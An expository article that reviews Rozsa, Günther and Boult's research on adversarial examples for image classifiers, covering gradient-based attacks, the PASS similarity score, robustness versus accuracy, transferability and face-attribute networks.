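# Manuel Günther's research on adversarial examples with Andras Rozsa and Terrance Boult

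## Adversarial examples and the tools the group used

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered with a small, deliberately chosen change so that the model misclassifies it. The change, called a perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. If $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct class, $f(x)$ the class the model assigns and $\eta$ the perturbation, then $x + \eta$ is an adversarial example when $f(x) = y$ but $f(x + \eta) \neq y$.

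Between 2016 and 2019, Andras Rozsa, Manuel Günther and Terrance Boult published six papers on adversarial examples. All three then worked at the Vision and Security Technology Lab of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. Günther had written his doctoral thesis on face recognition and was a research associate at the lab from 2015 to 2018. In July 2020 he became an assistant professor at the University of Zurich, a post he was due to leave by June 2026, according to the university's *(not so) Short Biography*.

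Rozsa is the first author of every paper, and Ethan Rudd, from the same lab, is a co-author of the first and the last. The venues below come from the University of Zurich's *List of Publications*. Some papers appeared online well before they were published at these venues, so the year beside the authors' names can be earlier than the venue's.

- International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR), 2016: *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, by Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), on networks that judge yes/no attributes of a face. It won the Best Student Paper award.
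- International Conference on Machine Learning and Applications (ICMLA), 2016: *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, by Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), a comparison of eight image networks.
- International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), 2017: *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, by Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), on an attack against face recognition systems.
- British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC), 2017: *Adversarial Robustness*, by Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), on Openmax, an output layer that can answer "unknown" and that Boult had helped to invent.
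- Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV), 2018: Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, on a training method meant to make networks harder to fool.
- Pattern Recognition Letters, 2019: *Facial Attributes*, by Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), a longer version of the ICPR study.

### Why the discovery surprised people

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The finding went against what people believed about generalisation, a network's ability to classify images that were not in its training set. Good networks could classify a new photograph of a dog, which differs from every dog in the training set by far more than a faint speckle, so people would have expected them to classify a speckled copy of a training image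 too. Szegedy and colleagues formalised this as the assumption that a network should give the correct class a high probability at every point within some small radius of a training image.

They broke that assumption for every image they tried, on every network. One of their networks, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, made no errors on its training images and 1.54% errors on new ones. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of 0.1, caused no errors. So the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds the directions that cause errors.

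The mistakes also carried over from one network to another, which the Colorado group calls portability and most other researchers call transferability. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and made adversarial examples for a network trained on one half. A differently built network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of them, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with under 3% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to virtually every image, much as there is a rational number close to any real number, but they acknowledged that they did not understand this deeply.

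Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks respond nearly linearly to their inputs, and a linear score is a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Shifting each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 50,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.01, a shift of one grey level per pixel raises the score by 500. A plain linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under such an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on the 0-to-1 scale. A change of that size is visible, though people can still read the digits.

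In the BANG paper, Rozsa and colleagues treat the cause of adversarial examples as an open question. They cite Luo and colleagues, who found that networks trained on less constrained pictures behave linearly only for changes to the recognised object, and Gu and Rigazio, who blamed the training procedure. BANG is based on Rozsa and colleagues' own theory, which also attributes the problem to training.

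### What an attack needs from a network

A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which turns its input into new numbers called activations. An image's deep feature at an inner layer is the vector of activations it produces there. Near the end, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. A final softmax layer converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, giving class $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

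A network that takes an image and outputs a class is called an end-to-end network. Face recognition systems often cannot work this way because they must recognise people who were not in the training data. Instead, their builders remove the last layer and compare two photographs by the distance between their deep features.

The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with label $y$. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. These slopes form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J$. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes this gradient in one backward pass.

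### From a gradient to a perturbation

The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would turn an image into a chosen class. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, had to compute many gradients for each image, and that made it slow. The fast gradient sign method (FGS) of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one:

$$\eta_{\text{FGS}} = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

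Every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up if raising it raises the loss and down otherwise. An obvious variation is to drop the sign and keep the slopes themselves. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, a workshop paper without Günther, called this the fast gradient value method (FGV):

$$\eta_{\text{FGV}} = \epsilon \,\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

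Here a pixel with a steep slope moves a lot and a pixel with a shallow one hardly moves.

An example with two pixels shows the difference between FGS and FGV. Suppose the score for the correct class is $3a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the pixel values. The score starts at 6, and the classification changes when it reaches zero. Raising the loss means lowering both pixels. FGS lowers them equally, so each must fall by 1.5, since $3 \times 1.5 + 1.5 = 6$. FGV lowers them in the ratio 3 to 1, so $a$ must fall by 1.8 and $b$ by 0.6, since $3 \times 1.8 + 0.6 = 6$. The table gives two common measures of a perturbation's size: the L2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm, which is its largest change to any one pixel value.

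| Method | Fall in each pixel | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| FGV | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.90 | 1.8 |

For a linear score, FGS reaches zero with the smallest possible L-infinity norm, and FGV does so with the smallest possible L2 norm. Real networks are only roughly linear, so for them the two formulas give only good estimates of the smallest perturbations. FGS perturbations cover almost the entire image, including the background, while FGV perturbations concentrate on the parts that affect the loss most.

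Both methods push an image away from its class without choosing where it ends up. The hot/cold attack, from the same workshop paper, chooses. It starts from the logits $h(x)$ and builds a vector with one entry per class. The original class $y$ is "cold" and gets the entry $-h_y(x)$. A selected other class $\tilde{y}$ is "hot" and gets $|h_{\tilde{y}}(x)|$, and all remaining entries are zero:

$$\omega_y = -h_y(x), \qquad \omega_{\tilde{y}} = |h_{\tilde{y}}(x)|, \qquad \omega_k = 0 \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

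For an image with logits of 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for truck, choosing dog as the hot class gives the vector $(-9, 7, 0)$. Backpropagating this vector to the pixels gives a direction that lowers the cat score and raises the dog score. The truck score doesn't affect the direction because its entry is 0. HC1 uses the closest-scoring rival as the hot class, as in this example. The BANG paper describes hot/cold as "non-gradient-based", which can mislead. The attack doesn't use the gradient of the training loss, but it still backpropagates through the network.

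Rozsa and colleagues invented hot/cold to produce training data, since it can produce a different example from each image for every rival class. They retrained LeNet, a small network that recognizes digits, on about 340,000 of these examples, with perturbations 5% larger than necessary. Errors on ordinary test digits fell from 0.937% to 0.673%, and errors on a held-out set of adversarial images fell from 64.21% to 14.85%. Retraining on FGS images gave error rates of 0.790% and 31.06%. The adversarial comparison favors hot/cold, though, because twelve of the fourteen kinds of image in the held-out set were hot/cold variants and the paper reports no new attacks on the retrained networks.

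FGS, FGV and hot/cold each supply only a direction. The group uses a line search to decide how far to go, which Rozsa and colleagues describe most clearly in the ICPR paper. The search doubles its step each time, so steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 reach distances of 1, 3, 7 and 15. Once the class changes, say between 7 and 15, a binary search within that interval finds the smallest distance that changes the class. The finished image has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues had fixed $\epsilon$ in advance and counted the errors. With a line search, every image gets its own $\epsilon$, and the size of the perturbation becomes a measure of how robust the network is.

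In the ICMLA paper, Rozsa and colleagues name two ways the search can fail. The direction may be zero at every pixel, or the pixel values may reach their limits before any step along it changes the class. Neither failure proves that the image is safe, because a different direction may work. A successful search finds the shortest step along one straight line, but there may be a much shorter one in another direction. Iterative attacks reduce this problem by taking a small step, recomputing the gradient and stepping again, but they take more computation.

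### Measuring how visible a change is

An adversarial example must change the predicted class, and its perturbation should also be imperceptible. Norms are poor measures of imperceptibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel sharply changes the values along every sharp edge, so both norms become large, yet a viewer sees the same photograph. Rozsa and colleagues point out that a single pixel's difference along a strong edge can push the L-infinity distance to its maximum. They wanted a measure that would accept whatever a person would take for another view of the same thing, so they proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS).

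Its calculation has two stages. First, a program aligns the altered image $\tilde{x}$ with the original $x$ by a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate and tilt a flat picture, and picks the one that makes the two images correlate best. This removes small movements. The second stage computes the structural similarity index (SSIM) of the aligned pair, a measure that Wang and colleagues had developed for judging image compression. In the neighbourhood of each pixel it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and pattern:

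$$\frac{k_1 + 2 m_1 m_2}{k_1 + m_1^2 + m_2^2} \cdot \frac{k_2 + 2 s_1 s_2}{k_2 + s_1^2 + s_2^2} \cdot \frac{k_3 + s_{12}}{k_3 + s_1 s_2}$$

In this formula $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the local means of the two images, $s_1$ and $s_2$ their local standard deviations and $s_{12}$ their covariance, while the constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ prevent division by zero. Averaging over all pixels gives the SSIM. If $\psi$ is the alignment, then

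$$\text{PASS}(\tilde{x}, x) = \text{SSIM}(\psi(\tilde{x}, x), x)$$

and a score of 1 means that the images are identical after alignment. The group can then write "imperceptible" into the definition as a minimum score. In the two face attribute papers the minimum is 0.95, a value taken from earlier research on just-noticeable differences. Rozsa and colleagues expect the right threshold to vary with the network and the kind of image.

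The choice of measure can reverse how two methods rank. On MNIST digits, FGS produced lower L-infinity norms than FGV but also clearly lower PASS scores, which means its changes were more noticeable by that measure. For a photograph of a goldfish, both methods changed the classification by GoogLeNet, an image recognition network, but damaged the picture too much to pass the threshold. HC1 produced an image that passed and that GoogLeNet classified as a "mud turtle".

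PASS also has limitations. SSIM works only on greyscale images, so the group converts colour images first, and a perturbation that changed a hue but not its grey level would not lower the score. The case for using PASS in place of human judgement rests on older vision research, because the workshop paper includes no test with viewers. The ICMLA paper reports L2 and L-infinity norms alongside PASS, so readers can check whether a result depends on the measure, but the Openmax paper's main results give only PASS.

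## Are more accurate image networks harder to fool?

Rozsa and colleagues used these attacks and measures to compare eight networks that classify photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, the oldest, had a top-1 error of 43.2%, meaning its highest-scoring class was wrong for 43.2% of ImageNet's validation images. Two VGG networks and two versions of GoogLeNet had error rates between 31.1% and 32.9%. Three residual networks, or ResNets, had the lowest error rates, at 27.1% with 50 layers, 25.7% with 101 and 25.1% with 152.

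The group took ten training images from each category, 10,000 in total, all of which the eight networks classified correctly. They ran FGS, FGV and HC1, each with the line search, on every image with every network. They counted a network as more robust if fooling it took perturbations with larger L2 and L-infinity norms and produced images with lower PASS scores. As accuracy rose, the norms generally grew and the PASS scores fell, so the group concluded that more accurate networks are harder to fool. They suggested that accurate networks learn features that put the classes further apart, which would help with both ordinary and altered photographs.

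Their illustration is a photograph of a tiger shark, which they attacked with FGV on four of the networks:

| Network | Top-1 error | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | PASS | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.6% | 15.84 | 1 | 0.9999 | white shark |
| BVLC-GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 60.93 | 3 | 0.9998 | hammerhead |
| ResNet-50 | 27.1% | 111.43 | 5 | 0.9992 | hammerhead |
| ResNet-152 | 25.1% | 165.93 | 9 | 0.9985 | white shark |

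Even the largest of these perturbations is tiny. The image has 150,528 colour values, three for each of its 224 × 224 pixels. On VGG-16, no value changed by more than one level on the 0-to-255 scale, so a norm of 15.84 corresponds to only about 251 changed values. On ResNet-152, the root-mean-square change was less than half a level.

### How far eight networks can support the claim

Eight networks from four families allow few independent comparisons, because accuracy and architecture vary together. VGG-16 and BVLC-GoogLeNet differ by only 0.6 points in error, yet fooling GoogLeNet on the shark took a perturbation with an L2 norm almost four times as large, which accuracy can hardly explain. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are easier to compare because they share a design, and fooling the more accurate ResNet-152 took a perturbation about 50% larger. But ResNet-152 is also three times as deep, and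 the result comes from one photograph.

The choice of images is another weakness. All 10,000 came from the training set, so the networks had already been trained to classify them correctly. A large network may classify its training images correctly by a wider margin than it does new ones. Requiring all eight networks to classify each image correctly could also bias the result, because an image that AlexNet barely gets right may be easy for ResNet-152.

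The line search also gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. If a ResNet's gradient is a poorer guide to the nearest boundary than VGG-16's, the ResNet will look more robust than it is. The extreme case is gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist. The measurements therefore depend on both how far away the boundary is and how well a search along one straight line finds it.

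### Many small steps within a fixed budget

Madry and colleagues (2017) helped to establish a stricter test. The evaluator fixes a budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change, and lets an attack take many small steps inside it. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

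where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel value that has strayed too far back to the limit. Each step is a small FGS step with a fresh gradient. The result is the network's robust accuracy, the share of images that it still classifies correctly after the attack. A stronger attack might lower that number further, so it too is an upper bound.

The test is poorly suited to the comparison that the Colorado group wanted to make, because it can't rank ordinary networks if they all score close to zero. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, applied it to an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 92.20% on unaltered images, 0.99% with a budget of 2/255 and 0.00% with 8/255. When scores are this low, measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each network is more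 informative, provided that the search for it is strong.

Writers on this subject often treat three different comparisons as one, though the answers so far have differed. The first is among ordinarily trained networks, which is the comparison the Colorado group made. The second is among networks that were all specially trained to resist attacks. The third is between versions of a single design with and without that special training, to see how much it reduces accuracy.

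### Ordinary networks compared

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the first comparison on a larger scale and came to the opposite conclusion. They tested 18 ImageNet networks on 1,000 validation images, leaving out images that a network already misclassified. Their main results come from two iterative attacks: one repeats FGS steps, and the other, by Carlini and Wagner, uses optimisation to minimise the perturbation's L2 norm. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network choose it. Both attacks succeeded almost every time.

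AlexNet, second from the bottom in accuracy, turned out to be the most robust of the 18. Su and colleagues fitted a line for the L-infinity norm:

$$\text{smallest perturbation} = \big(2.9 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 6.2\big) \times 10^{-2}$$

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network at 82.7%. Halving the error rate lowers the value by about 0.02. The trend held with the least likely class as the target. It also held on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so selecting images this way doesn't by itself make accurate networks look robust.

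The line is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six networks. These six form the "Pareto frontier", the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and robustness. Higher accuracy always comes with lower robustness along such a frontier, because a network that was better on both would keep the other off it. The line would therefore slope downward even if accuracy and robustness rose together across most of the 18 networks. Some networks did badly on both, such as MobileNet-0.50-160, which had 59.1% accuracy and was among the easiest to fool.

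Other parts of the study fit the Colorado result better. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust by the L-infinity norm, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. Their data contradict a general rule that accuracy brings robustness, since AlexNet, at the low end of accuracy, and NASNet, at the high end, are both exceptions.

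More recent figures are just as mixed. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes four ordinarily trained networks on ImageNet100, attacked with a budget of 0.25. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate (83.30%) and the most robust (57.48% under attack). VGG-16 was second in accuracy (82.52%) but last in robustness (41.36%), behind ResNet-50, which was less accurate (79.00%) but more robust (45.92%). VGG-16 was also the easiest to fool in the shark example, yet it is on Su and colleagues' frontier and was more robust in their tests than more accurate ResNets. Because one design's rank can change this much with the attack, the images and the training, accuracy alone is a poor guide to an ordinary network's robustness.

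### What robust training costs

The usual special training is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks each batch of images and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. With a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.00% to 41.93%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.20% to 79.57%. Mixing ordinary images into each batch brought accuracy on unaltered images back up to 84.72% but reduced robust accuracy to 37.56%.

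They argued that this trade-off can be unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of $d$ further features is a noisy number with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. Each of these is almost useless for predicting $y$ on its own, but their average predicts it well. With 10,000 of them and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches $y$ more than 99% of the time.

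An attacker who may shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move that average to $-0.03y$, and now its sign is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely touches the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack, and to do better it must rely on the weak ones. The theorem makes this exact: a classifier with accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

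$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the problem itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs don't resemble the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose that images from different classes always differ by at least $2r$. An image altered by less than $r$ is then still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and also robust to every change below $r$. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in the L-infinity norm, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks are usually limited to 0.031. In a version of ImageNet with a few broad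 classes, the figures are 0.180 and 0.005 once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed. The artificial classes have no such gap, because their noise overlaps.

The reply shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but not how to train one. The nearest-class rule requires knowing the full extent of each class, including photographs nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they measured datasets, while the theorem concerns whole distributions. They attributed the loss of accuracy in practice to current training methods, which generalise badly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of training images correctly, but only 83.51% of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. On the digit images of SVHN, adding it to a robust training method called TRADES raised accuracy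 from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66%, so robust training still reduced accuracy.

Robust image networks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models. For ImageNet, 30 robust models trailed the published accuracy of ordinary models with the same architectures by 8.52 points on average. The worst was 20.51 points behind and the best 0.39 points ahead. The most robust of them had an accuracy of 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Bunzel took the baselines from earlier publications instead of retraining the networks side by side, so differences in training recipes may account for part of the gap.

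None of this directly refutes the 2016 finding, because adversarial training can lower the accuracy of every network and still leave the more accurate ones more robust than the rest.

### Robust networks compared

That is roughly what happens. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list 21 robustly trained ImageNet models with their accuracy on the same 1,000 images, before and after attacks with a budget of 4/255. Four of them served as the study's main models:

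| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the two columns are bound to be somewhat linked. But from the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 8.7 points and robust accuracy by 20.1, more than that limit would explain. The other 17 models follow the pattern loosely. Two of them both have an accuracy of 75.3%, but one gets 47.0% under attack and the other 38.8%. Larger models tended to do better on both measures, and the training recipes also differed, so these results, like those from 2016, don't establish that higher accuracy itself makes a network harder to fool.

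Robust accuracy also doesn't measure the mismatch between networks and people, which is part of what made adversarial examples interesting in the first place. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust networks disagreed and asked 60 people to classify them. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, but the 17 models not used to make the images agreed with people only 67.3% of the time. Models that scored higher on the robustness benchmark did not tend to agree with people more often.

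### Do the attacks carry over to other networks?

Rozsa and colleagues also tested every adversarial example on the seven networks that they had not used to make it. The examples carried over mainly between close relatives. For FGS the rates were:

| Pair of networks | Carried over | In the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 29.00% | 27.59% |
| BVLC-GoogLeNet to Princeton-GoogLeNet | 14.23% | 12.88% |
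| ResNet-101 to ResNet-50 | 12.13% | 7.97% |

FGV and HC1 examples made on one network fooled another at most 9.99% of the time. HC1 reached that rate with examples made on ResNet-152, the most accurate network, and tested on AlexNet, the least accurate. Examples made on AlexNet almost never fooled the other networks. The group assumed that ResNet examples transfer better because they contain stronger perturbations.

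They attribute FGS's lead to the way it changes all pixels equally, including those that hardly matter to the network under attack but may matter to another. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the changes' pattern from that of their total size. For a roughly linear network, FGS needs a larger L2 norm than FGV to reach the same boundary, and a larger perturbation might transfer better whatever its pattern. Scaling FGV examples up to the same L2 norm would have helped to separate the two effects.

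The group judged the security threat from portability to be "moderate, at most", citing the low rates and defences already in use. Many systems classify several crops of an image and combine the answers, or average several networks, and few examples carried over from one ResNet to another.

But the rates are low largely because the search stops at the first point where one network changes its classification. The example barely crosses that network's boundary, and because another network's boundary is slightly different, the example is often still on the correct side of it. An attacker who can't see the target network has no reason to stop there. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that their rates on digits rose steeply when they enlarged the perturbations. Su and colleagues, who tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks, also found that FGS examples transferred better with larger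 steps, and that examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for minimal changes, transferred worst. They agreed with the Colorado group that most examples transfer best within a family of networks, but found that examples made on VGG fooled networks of all kinds.

Attacks designed to carry over have since become much stronger. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and recorded how often other networks misclassified them:

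| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| FGS, repeated | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a newer gradient-based attack | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 46.3% |

Repeating FGS makes it fool the network it was aimed at almost every time, but makes it less effective on other networks. This agrees with the 2016 observation that the cruder attack transfers better. GRA largely removes this trade-off, and fools even Swin and ViT, vision transformers with a very different design from ResNet-50. Averaging several networks also protects less than it seemed to, because one family of current attacks targets several networks at once.

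In response to larger perturbations, the Colorado group argued that a visibly noisy image isn't adversarial, and that an output layer such as Openmax would probably label it "unknown". Human tests give some support to the point about visibility. In *SCOOTER* (2025), an attack that was designed to transfer between networks and had won a 2021 competition failed a statistical test of whether people find its images indistinguishable from real ones. But visible noise only protects a system if a person checks the images, and many systems run without such checks.

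Robustly trained networks can also be fooled. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks in a study of 181 models, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Attackers did better when the network they practised on and the target were both ordinary or both robust. Earlier benchmarks had used only ordinary networks for practice, and Fenaux and colleagues calculated that this can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. The average advantage of practising on a robust network was modest, though. Against robust ImageNet targets, even the least effective robust practice network lowered the target's accuracy by 1.71 points more than ordinary ones did.

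## Face attribute networks and BANG training: what a failed attack shows

In their work on face attributes and BANG, the Colorado group reported networks that their attacks often failed to fool. A failed attack can mean that the network is robust, or only that the attack searched in a bad direction. The group mostly interpreted the failures as robustness, but some of their own figures suggest bad search directions.

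### Forty networks and an attack made for them

Face attributes include smiling, wearing a hat and having a big nose. Software can use them to search for a person by description or to rule out a false match. For the ICPR paper, Rozsa and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs with labels for 40 attributes, and trained a separate 16-layer VGG network for each attribute. Each network outputs one score $f(x)$, and a score above zero means that the attribute is present. Training minimises the squared loss

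$$J = (f(x) - y)^2$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the attribute is present and $-1$ if it is absent. The mean error on new photographs was 9.20%, against 12.70% for the best earlier system and 19.96% for always giving the commoner answer.

The group then attacked all 40 networks on 1,000 training images, which makes 40,000 classifications, of which 36,210 were correct. Besides FGS they used a new attack, the fast flipping attribute method (FFA), which pushes the score towards zero from whichever side it is on:

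$$\eta_{\text{FFA}} = -w\, f(x)\, \nabla_x f(x)$$

The line search sets $w$. The formula in the ICPR paper omits the factor $f(x)$, but the paper describes backpropagating the inverted score, which supplies the factor. Without it, the attack would lower scores that are already negative.

FFA can work where FGS fails because raising the squared loss does not always move the score towards the decision boundary at zero. The gradient of the loss is $2(f(x) - y)\nabla_x f(x)$. When the attribute is present, $y = 1$. If the score is 0.8, FGS raises the loss by lowering the score, so both attacks move it towards zero. If the score is 1.2, FGS raises the loss by raising the score further from the boundary, while FFA still lowers it. This explanation follows from the formulas but does not appear in either version of the paper.

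FGS produced adversarial examples for 8,345 of the correct classifications and FFA for 13,268. In the 2019 journal version, Rozsa and colleagues also trained networks with softmax loss, which helps test the overshooting explanation. Softmax loss has no overshoot because it keeps falling as the correct class pulls ahead. When both attacks took many small steps and visibility didn't matter, FGS flipped 56.6% of correct classifications on the squared-loss networks and 88.5% on the softmax ones. FFA gained less, going from 65.7% to 80.5%. Overshooting can't fully explain FFA's advantage, though, because FFA also beat FGS on the softmax networks, by 57.2% to 32.5%, with a single line search and a minimum PASS score of 0.95. This is probably because FFA, like FGV, keeps the raw slopes and so disturbs less of the picture.

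Softmax loss can also mislead an attacker when there are many classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two possible results of an attack on a network with 1,000 classes. In the first, the correct class might have a probability of 0.0011 and every other class about 0.001 or less, so the answer is still correct, but the loss is about 6.8. In the second, the correct class has a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, which makes it an adversarial example, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss will therefore choose the first.

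When misclassified images are included, FFA found 16,021 vulnerable classifications under squared loss and 23,791 under softmax loss. The networks were about equally accurate, with mean errors of 9.20% and 9.30%. In the ICPR paper, the group calls the difference in error not statistically significant but reports a p-value of 0.0003, which would normally be highly significant. In the journal version, the p-value is 0.09. The group concluded that softmax networks are more vulnerable, but the counts also depend on how well each attack suits each loss.

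### Attributes that would not flip

The attack could flip the classification of most images for Big Nose or Young, but of none for Wavy Hair or Wearing Necklace. The ICPR paper describes the networks for some attributes as "generally robust" and calls this surprising, since no previously tested network had resisted such attacks without special training.

The journal version undermines that reading. Even with many steps and no limit on visibility, FFA flipped only 65.7% of the correct classifications on the squared-loss networks. Every network did better than always giving the same answer, so each must classify some photographs as having the attribute and others as lacking it. An attacker with no limit could therefore flip any classification by replacing the photograph with one that the network classifies the other way, so the remaining 34.3% are failures of the attack. It is unknown how many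 of those photographs have an *imperceptible* adversarial example.

The journal version also adds the mixed objective optimization network (MOON), which Rudd, Günther and Boult had designed to judge all 40 attributes at once. FGS raises the total loss and can't target a single attribute, so the group attacked MOON only with FFA. They could flip almost every attribute, which suggests that necklaces and wavy hair are not inherently hard to attack. With many small steps and the PASS limit, FFA flipped 73.8% of MOON's correct classifications, compared with 59.7% for the separate networks. MOON had a slightly lower error, 9.06%, and Rozsa and colleagues remark that accuracy and robustness "are not necessarily correlated", which conflicts with their ImageNet study. The difference in accuracy is too small to be strong evidence either way.

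Flipping one attribute on MOON often flipped related ones. More than 70% of the examples made for Goatee, Mustache or Sideburns also changed No Beard. On the separate networks, only 26% of the Goatee examples also changed No Beard.

### Misclassified images that a small change corrects

The group also ran the same attacks on images that a network got wrong. If an imperceptible change corrected the answer, they called the original image a natural adversarial sample. With FFA, the group found 2,753 of these among the 3,790 misclassifications, or nearly 73%. On MOON, the share was about 95%.

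The ICPR paper states the similarity condition backwards, as a PASS score below 0.95. The journal version corrects it to at least 0.95 and reports the same counts, so the error was probably only in the printed formula.

Wrong answers flipped more readily than correct ones, which Rozsa and colleagues found astonishing. However, these were training images, and training had been pulling their scores towards the correct side, so many were probably just on the wrong side of zero. It is more puzzling that further training left so many of them there. After two passes through the training data, the networks had 2,918 natural adversarial samples, and 1,639 of them still were when training ended. The finished networks classified 1,048 of the other 1,279 correctly. The journal version suggests that so many remained because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image,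 so adjusting a filter to fix one local detail changes its response everywhere else.

### Evolutionary stalling and the BANG formulas

BANG, short for Batch Adjusted Network Gradients, came from a theory of how training leaves images close to a boundary between classes. A network learns from a batch of images at a time, and the images it gets badly wrong have the largest gradients. Once the network classifies an image correctly, that image has little further influence on the weights. Rozsa and colleagues argue that the network then stops improving around that image, which they call evolutionary stalling, so the image may stay near the boundary, where a small change can push it back across.

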